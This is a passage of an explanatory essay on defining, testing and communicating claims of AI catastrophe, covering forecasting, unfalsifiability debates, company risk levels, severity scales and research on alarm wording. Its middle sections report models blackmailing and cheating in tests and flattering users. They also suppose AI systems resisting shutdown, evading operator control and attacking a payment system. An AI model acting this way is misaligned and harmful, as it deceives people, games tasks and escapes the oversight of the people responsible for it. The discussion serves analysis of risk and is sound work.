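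So better definitions would probably not end the dispute about extinction. But the figure of 4 per cent may be too low. Speakers left about 40 per cent of definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and could have misclassified differences in meaning as differences in forecasts. Verbal disputes are also likely to be more common among people who exchange slogans or sign one-sentence letters than among podcast guests, who have hours to explain themselves. In the same study, debates about AI companions depended more on definitions, such as what counts as a genuine relationship, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

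### When a claim is too ambiguous to test

Every claim has some borderline cases. Version A of the example doesn't specify whether a missing person counts as dead, but it would still give a clear verdict on nearly every event that might happen. A claim is too ambiguous to test if any of the following is true:

- Reasonable readings give opposite verdicts on the same facts, and nothing in the claim or its context favours one of them. The original warning about AI fails in this way after the imagined attack on the grid.
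- The author accepts none of the precise versions that others propose and doesn't offer another. Rejecting the first few is fair, since they may be bad versions. Someone who rejects every possible version has not yet said anything that could be wrong.
- The author changes the reading after the event. James Grant's move from prices in shops to prices on Wall Street is a clear case, because consumer prices are what most readers of the letter would have had in mind.

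The author can prevent the third problem by publishing one interpretation of the word before the event. Readers can check for the first two by describing an imaginary event and asking the author whether it would count. A refusal to answer is some evidence of a problem, although the author may not have considered the case. The same test works for reassurances. If a company calls a risk "very low" but won't say whether one disaster in a hundred years would contradict that description, its claim is no more informative than a vague warning.

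### Clear claims that are hard to test

Some claims pass the clarity test and still resist testing, for reasons that have nothing to do with their wording.

Some "could" claims give a probability. "Version A has at least a 5 per cent chance" is clear, but no single outcome can refute it, so the forecaster has to be scored on many questions. Other "could" claims describe an ability, as in "this model could break into a well-defended network". One successful demonstration proves such a claim, but even a hundred failures don't disprove it, because the next testers might write better instructions.

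Conditional claims have a different problem. "If a company releases this model without safeguards, there is a 10 per cent chance of version A" can't be scored unless a company does so, and people who believe the claim will try to prevent that. Forecasters can answer a set of conditional questions and be scored only on those whose conditions are met. Those cases may be unrepresentative, because companies are more likely to release models they think are safe.

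Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. Suppose a forecaster honestly believes the chance is 5 per cent. Her forecast can be scored only if extinction hasn't happened, so she would get 0.0025, while someone who answered 0 per cent would get a perfect 0. A contest that includes this question therefore rewards people for reporting no risk.

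#### Earlier signs and other forecasters

Intermediate indicators offer a partial way round this. An indicator is an earlier event that would be more likely if the danger were real. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that future AI systems will resist shutdown in a way that people can't overcome. Before any evidence comes in, she says how likely a certain event is by 2029, for example that an AI system keeps itself running for 30 days against its developer's efforts. She gives 40 per cent if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it isn't. If the event happens, her estimate of the danger should rise to

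(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31 per cent

If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to about 7 per cent. The indicator can only shift her estimate this much if it is much more likely under one view than under the other. Optimists and pessimists who both expect AI to score well on next year's tests will learn nothing about extinction from the results. Good indicators are hard to find. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts from opposing sides worked together for months and converged very little.

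Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses other people's judgement in place of the missing answer. Forecasters predict what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and earn a reward for getting close. If the two groups can't communicate, each has reason to think hard about the question, because it expects the other to do the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for questions that nobody could settle within a few years. Its weakness is that it rewards agreement. A forecaster who has good reasons to believe 10 per cent, but expects the other group to say 1 per cent, scores better by answering 1 per cent. Both groups also get excellent scores when they share a mistake.

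### The resolution criteria of a live question

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a long-running question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs before 2100, will be due to an AI "failure-mode". The question defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10 per cent in the world's population within five years or less. The same series includes equivalent questions about nuclear war, engineered organisms and other causes.

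The measure, threshold, population and time limit are all definite, but because the question measures the change in population rather than the number of deaths, a slower disaster would have to kill more people to count. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and births currently exceed deaths by roughly 70 million a year. A disaster that struck within a week would have to kill about 830 million people. If birth rates held up, one that took five years would have to kill nearly 1.2 billion, some 40 per cent more, since about 350 million people would be added in the meantime.

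The causal condition is much weaker. Suppose a terrorist uses an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people. The AI did what its user asked, so it is unclear whether this is an AI failure, an engineered pandemic or both. A nuclear war that began when a military AI system misread a radar signal would raise the same problem. The clairvoyant would have to ask what "failure-mode" covers, so the question fails the clarity test for two of the routes to disaster that people worry about most. Metaculus's administrators would have to decide whether such cases count.

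The question also leaves out permanence, so anyone who cites it as a forecast of existential catastrophe is citing the wrong question.

The question is conditional on a global catastrophe occurring by 2100, so its answer isn't the probability of an AI catastrophe. To get that, a reader has to multiply the answer by the probability of any global catastrophe by 2100. For illustration, if those figures were 25 and 20 per cent, the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 5 per cent. If no catastrophe occurs by 2100, the question has no answer and nobody gets a score, so forecasters have little to gain from answering carefully.

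### The charge that extinction claims are unfalsifiable

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this charge in June 2023, in an essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He called the position of those who warn that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific", and asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. As an argument, this has four premises, the last of which he leaves implicit:

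1. A scientific claim contains a hypothesis that some observation could prove false.
2. People who warn of extinction offer no such hypothesis and no sign of approaching danger.
3. Their main answer is that nobody can prove it won't happen, which is no evidence that it will.
4. Governments shouldn't take drastic measures because of a claim that isn't scientific.

The first premise counts against only some warnings. "AI will kill everyone before 2050" is easy to falsify, since one person alive on 1 January 2050 would be enough, but nobody could confirm it. "AI will kill everyone eventually" and "AI could kill everyone" are compatible with anything we might observe. A claim that nobody can test may still be true, but its author has to support it in some other way, usually by testing the premises behind it.

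Andreessen's second premise was a fair description of much of the debate in 2023. Three months after his essay, Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, and other companies followed with their own lists of dangerous abilities. These documents are only a partial answer to his question about the danger zone, because a dangerous ability is one premise of an argument about extinction.

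He is right that "You can't prove it won't happen" is no evidence, but many people who worry about extinction describe a mechanism for it, and opponents can dispute each step.

The fourth premise is too strong. Engineers who design a store for nuclear waste can't test it for 100,000 years, so they test the rock, the containers and the seals, and calculate the rest. Governments act on such calculations. Andreessen's argument would be stronger with a weaker premise. If a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *d*, it is worth taking when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Someone who demands a costly measure therefore has to give at least a rough value for *d*, which a vague warning doesn't provide.

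The charge also applies to Andreessen's own essay. He predicts that AI, if governments allow it to spread, "may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time". This prediction is conditional, hedged with "may", and has no date. He is also certain that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will", but doesn't say what observation would change his mind. The two sides don't always need the same amount of evidence, though. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of doom or of safety claims to understand AI well enough to predict some of what it will do next year, which is a much stronger claim than giving extinction a 5 per cent chance because the matter is poorly understood.

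#### A more careful version

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) direct the charge of unfalsifiability at one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-authors co-founded an AI company that, in their words, critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. They agree that asking for evidence from a superintelligent system would be unreasonable, but they want a theory that also predicts something about present systems. They call a theory that predicts only what superintelligent AI will do "functionally unfalsifiable".

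Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange preferences that only partly overlap with what people want. As evidence, they list cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and flattered users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the list supports a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. This reply seems to conflict with their title, which implies that the theory can't be tested. If the behaviour of today's models can count against the theory, it has some testable content.

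Barnett and colleagues' complaint is more convincing where it concerns friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its aims, because companies trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the colleague, unlike the chatbot, hasn't been rewarded millions of times for seeming generous. But if supporters of a theory treat bad behaviour as confirming it and don't count good behaviour against it, they should say what evidence would count against it.

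The two sides also disagree about whether people will get several chances to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety methods must work the first time an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, so developers can find and correct faults. The attack on Hugging Face fits both accounts. Barnett and colleagues can treat it as a fault that people caught and will fix, but it can also be, as Yudkowsky and Soares might see it, a weak system failing in a way that a strong one won't.

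A useful test would need a measurement for which the two sides predict different results. They might agree on a set of situations unlike any in training, keep it secret from developers, and measure how often each new model evades its operators' control. Barnett and colleagues should expect the rate to fall as developers learn. Yudkowsky and Soares might expect it to stay level or rise. If they also expect it to fall, because more capable models would hide their aims, they should say so before the results come in, and both sides would then need another indicator.

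### Do company risk levels measure risk?

Companies have tried to provide testable signs by sorting models into levels. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether these levels measure what they appear to measure. She treats version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, which social scientists use to estimate something they can't observe directly from things they can. Schools, for example, use exam marks to estimate a pupil's mathematical ability. Anthropic used test scores, attempts to misuse the model and the circumstances of release to estimate catastrophic risk and place each model on a rising scale of AI Safety Levels.

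A good measure is reliable, meaning different evaluators get the same result, and valid, meaning the result reflects what they want to know. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

Reliability is the easier of the two to check. Two teams could assess the same models separately and compare their levels, but a high rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose each team puts 90 per cent of models in the lower of two levels. If they assigned them at random they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 88 per cent, they have achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance:

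(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

Kasirzadeh raises six problems, most of which concern validity. Anthropic assessed models one at a time, so it could miss the danger from two models that are each safe alone but dangerous together. It counted only harm that a model causes directly, which left out an arms race that AI helps to start. The scale had no defined top. The company gave no rigorous justification for thresholds such as "thousands of deaths", and a developer could argue for a higher threshold to get its model a lower level. Testers can't try every misuse a determined attacker might think of. Nothing held developers responsible for assigning a dangerous model too low a level.

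Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and dropped the general figure for deaths, so parts of this critique are out of date. Dropping the figure doesn't answer her objection about thresholds, but any exact threshold is partly arbitrary, so a company can't fully meet her demand for a rigorous justification. It can still give reasons for choosing thousands rather than millions, and an outside body can check whether the choice suits the company.

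Validity is much harder to establish for catastrophic risk than for mathematical ability. A school can check whether pupils with high marks do well in later courses, but no AI catastrophe has occurred against which to compare the risk levels. Researchers could instead check whether models at higher levels are involved in minor incidents more often, but companies put stronger safeguards on those models. If the safeguards work, the most dangerous models may have the fewest incidents, and the levels will look invalid even if they identified those models correctly.

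Some of this difficulty disappears if a level describes only an ability, as OpenAI's "Critical" does, because testers can confirm an ability. Kasirzadeh suggests that developers leave wider safety margins at the higher levels, and that outside panels revise the criteria over time. Both measures would improve reliability and reduce the temptation to choose a convenient level. But there would still be no record of catastrophes to draw on, so inferring risk from ability would still depend on an argument that people have to examine for themselves.

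## Whether the meanings should be fixed

Suppose an AI agent attacks the payment system of a small country. Pharmacies can't restock, 900 people die, and the economy loses $40 billion before payments resume six weeks later. The death toll is far above California's threshold for a catastrophe. On the British risk register's scale, the attack would be "significant" for deaths but "catastrophic" for economic damage. It would not count as "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the $40 billion would fall in the gap between two grades of the Delphi scale.

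People who write such documents could agree on one severity scale for the whole field, keep their own definitions and state them in every document, or drop the numbers and rely on the plain meaning of the words.

### One scale for the whole field

The argument for a shared scale has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments, companies and the public need to compare risks that different people describe.
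2. They can do so only if the same label stands for the same amount of harm.
3. Authors who set their own thresholds choose very different ones.
4. So one body should fix the amounts for everybody.

A shared scale would also make companies easier to hold to account, since none of them could move its threshold after an incident.

Nuclear regulators already have such a scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Japanese regulators first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and a month after it began at 7, so people abroad could see how much worse the accident was than first reported. But Chernobyl is also at level 7, even though the regulators estimated at the time that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

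The OECD has since graded harm from AI, this time without numbers. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and laws to define three grades:

| Grade | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AI incident | Harm to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
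| Serious AI incident | A death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious case of the other harms |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

The definition of a disaster is based on those of the United Nations and the Red Cross, and it measures harm against the victims' ability to cope. An AI failure that closes the only hospital in a remote town may therefore be a disaster, even though the same failure would not be one in London. The definitions also cover a "series of events", so they can include small harms that accumulate, which California's "single incident" rule excludes.

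But the top grade covers everything from the town without a hospital to the end of humanity. Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction define "serious" for itself. Two governments could therefore adopt the OECD's three grades, rank them in the same order, and still disagree about where most events belong.

#### Cliff edges, gaming and harms without a unit

A scale with numbers creates cliff edges, where one more casualty changes an event's legal status. A continuous scale would avoid this. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson graded wars by the logarithm of the number of people killed, and the same formula would work for AI:

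magnitude = log₁₀(deaths)

Fifty deaths score 1.70 and 51 score 1.71. A million deaths score 6, and the death of everyone alive scores 9.9. If a law attaches a duty to a particular score, a single death can again decide whether the duty applies, but legislators can make the jump in obligations smaller. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry uses two limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Safety engineers usually hold that an operator whose risk falls between two such limits must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

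Companies may also game a threshold, as Ziosi and colleagues warn in discussing schemes that sort AI systems into classes. In France, where many labour rules apply to firms with 50 or more employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size. An AI company can't choose how many people an accident kills, but it might report two linked failures as separate incidents, or pick the assumptions that bring an expected loss down to $900 million. Having an outside body count the damage would remove much of the opportunity to do this.

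Harms without a natural unit are a more serious problem for a shared scale. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects 100,000 job applicants because of their ethnicity. Nobody dies, and the financial loss may be hard to measure. If the scale leaves such harms out, governments will tend to neglect them. To include them, its designers must decide how many rejections are as bad as a death. The Delphi study, for example, puts authoritarian lock-in in the same grade as a million deaths. Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination is hard to estimate even with qualitative grades, and that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. The best answer is probably to keep separate scales for deaths, money and rights and never merge them, although this gives up part of the comparison that a shared scale was meant to provide.

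#### What risk managers haven't agreed on

Even a perfect scale of severity wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies first decide what probability of a given amount of harm is acceptable, and then use that decision to limit what their models can do. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly start from the models' abilities instead. Some treat a dangerous ability as a reason not to release the model, and others as a reason to add safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

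Companies also increasingly report "marginal" risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be what people could do without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk can grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, over ten releases, even though each increase was acceptable.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts lack consensus from those where companies fail to apply what experts already agree on. They put the modelling of rare and complex risks in the first group and the inconsistent use of acceptance criteria in the second. If they are right, regulators could require companies to apply their acceptance criteria consistently before experts agree on how to model these risks. A common limit on the probability of catastrophe would be much harder to enforce, because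 there is no accepted way yet to estimate that probability.

### A definition in every document

The argument for local definitions is that a threshold should suit the decision that depends on it, and these decisions differ. An aircraft engineer needs "catastrophic" to cover the loss of a 50-seat plane, but a national emergency planner who used the same threshold would have too many catastrophes to rank. If each states their threshold, readers will know what each means, so separate definitions do no harm.

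That conclusion depends on readers seeing the definition, and headlines usually omit it. In the IPCC experiment, even a list of definitions one click away barely helped readers.

When twelve documents each use their own definitions, careful readers also have 66 pairs to compare (12 × 11 ÷ 2). They would need only 12 figures if every author added the threshold on one common measure, such as deaths.

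This suggests a compromise that is probably better than any of the three pure policies. Authors would keep the thresholds that suit their purpose but state them using common measures, both in the sentence where the word first appears and in the press release. "Catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage)" is clumsy, and a journalist may cut the part in brackets. But the journalist would have seen the figures, and a reader who wondered what the word meant could find them quickly.

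### Plain meaning

Those who prefer plain meaning can argue as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance every way in which a new technology might do grave harm.
2. Any numerical definition will therefore leave out some grave harms.
3. Competent speakers can recognise a catastrophe without a number.
4. So a policy should use the ordinary word and leave hard cases to judgement.

Numerical thresholds for deaths and damage aren't enough to define "catastrophic", because a bloodless seizure of power could fall below all of them. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that precise rules take more work to write than standards such as "reasonable care", but less work to apply. A precise rule is therefore worth writing mainly when the same situation comes up often. Catastrophes are rare and unlike one another, which also favours a standard. But companies have to judge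 catastrophic risk at every major release, so they apply the word far more often than catastrophes occur.

The main objection is that AI companies would be judging their own models. A court decides whether a driver took reasonable care, but when Anthropic relies on the "plain meaning" of "catastrophic risk", it makes the first judgement about whether its own models pose one, and it may sincerely judge in its own favour. An outside reviewer with the power to overrule the company would answer most of this objection. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk assessments and published its disagreements, but it can't stop a release.

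People who understand the word "catastrophe" also disagree about how much harm it requires. They would all apply it to a million deaths, but the disputes that matter in law and policy are usually about much smaller events.

### What stronger words do to an audience

Some speakers want to keep strong words available because they hope to make people act, and they think a mild name makes a grave danger seem less urgent. Climate campaigners have argued for this most openly. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, a study of public reactions in Taiwan, describes how scientists and newspapers such as the Guardian came to prefer "climate emergency" and "climate crisis", both because they thought these terms more accurate and because they wanted to urge governments and the public to respond before the damage became irreversible.

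The Climate Reality Project, a campaign group, cites a study by the company SPARK Neuro in which "climate crisis" produced an emotional response at least 60 per cent stronger than "climate change" did. But an emotional response may not lead to action, and three larger experiments found little or no benefit from the stronger terms. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed people news stories on Twitter that used different terms. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, asked Americans how concerned they were about the problem, using one of five names for it. Goldwert, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, compared ten names.

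| Experiment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Hart | 2,333 | No effect on fear, hope, policy support or intended political action |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues | 5,137 in the United States | About 70% concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65% about "crisis" or "emergency" |
| Goldwert and colleagues | 6,132 in two studies, one covering 63 countries | 74% and 57% willing to act, whatever the term |

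Bruine de Bruin thinks people were less concerned about "crisis" and "emergency" because the terms are new, according to Grist, a climate news site. The difference of five points is small compared with the 54-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. The USC Price School reports that in the same experiment 91 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned about "climate change".

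Stronger terms may also make a message less effective. "Climate emergency" made the stories in Feldman and Hart's experiment seem less credible and less newsworthy, though Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) describes the effect as small. Grist mentions two earlier studies with worse results. American students who read about a "climate crisis" in 2013 were less concerned than those who read about "climate disruption", and in Taiwan the crisis framing backfired among conservatives. Feldman and Hart found neither effect.

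The subject of a story about climate change affected people more consistently than the term it used. The New Statesman (2021) reports that news about the effects of climate change raised people's fear and weakened their belief that they could do anything about it. If the same is true of AI, describing how an attack on a power grid would unfold and what could prevent it should influence people more than choosing between "serious" and "catastrophic".

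These results may not fully apply to AI risk. "Climate change" and "climate crisis" are two names for the same thing, whereas changing "a risk" to "a catastrophic risk" changes the claim. Many Americans also have settled opinions about climate change, which a single word can't change much. Fewer people have settled opinions about an AI catastrophe, so wording may have more effect. The experiments also measured reactions to a brief exposure, whereas years of hearing about a "crisis" could build support or wear people out.

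Speakers may have other reasons to choose strong words even if those words persuade nobody. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), an article by a former head of a local newsroom, responds to the null results by arguing that word choice also has moral and legal aspects, and that precision matters in journalism, policy and law. This is a good reason to say "catastrophic" when, and only when, the evidence supports it.

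#### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of extinction warnings worry instead that the warnings distract people from AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in which Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this fear with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

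| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

After a correction for the large number of tests, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The −0.42 is what the critics would predict and came very close to significance, but it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

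Headlines about extinction increased people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. The experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because critics also fear that such warnings divert newspaper coverage, research money and legislators' time, which is limited even if voters can worry about two things at once.

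Whether warnings of extinction move people to act is a separate matter. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk scored lowest on average.

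The result is useful to campaigners, but it doesn't fully support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. The method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. The experiment also compared topics, not stronger and weaker words for the same topic. It measured what people found compelling in a survey, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, which is a reason for others to repeat the test.

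### Warnings that come to nothing

People may stop trusting a speaker who often warns of catastrophes that don't happen. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's share of false alarms increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Residents of areas with more false alarms had apparently learned to ignore the warnings.

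Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reached a different conclusion. The local rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people took protective action, and most people didn't know the rate. Casualty records are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there.

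In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads after receiving advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

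Warnings about AI differ from these in one important way. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and then everybody knows whether the tornado came. A warning that AI "could" cause a catastrophe never expires, so one listener may count three quiet years as a false alarm while another sees them as luck. Even a dated warning isn't false just because nothing happens. If a forecaster gives 20 independent warnings, each with a correct probability of 5 per cent, the chance that none of the events occurs is

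0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

So an excellent forecaster has a better than one-in-three chance of seeming to raise false alarms. Stating the 5 per cent each time is the best protection, because the audience can't tell from the word "catastrophic" alone that they should expect most of the predicted events not to happen.

### Keeping a word in reserve

Habitual use may also leave speakers with no stronger word when something worse happens. "Awful" once meant inspiring awe, and now people use it for things that are merely unpleasant. Calling an event "catastrophic" conveys that it is worse than the harms people have in mind. If companies and newspapers use the word for every large data breach, people will come to include data breaches among those harms, and anyone warning about a million deaths will need another word.

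Australia's fire services had this problem with "extreme", their top rating when bushfires killed 173 people in Victoria in February 2009. The rating covered too many days for residents to know which ones were exceptionally dangerous, so later that year the services added "catastrophic" above it.

The same thing could happen to any replacement, so stronger vocabulary is at best a temporary solution. "Existential" is already losing force, since some people use it for anything that threatens an industry or a company. Overuse doesn't weaken numbers in this way. A speaker who has called a data breach "catastrophic" can still warn of a million deaths, which is magnitude 6 on Richardson's scale. But someone with half an hour to evacuate a burning district needs a single word that people will obey, and fire services can keep such a word effective only by using it rarely.
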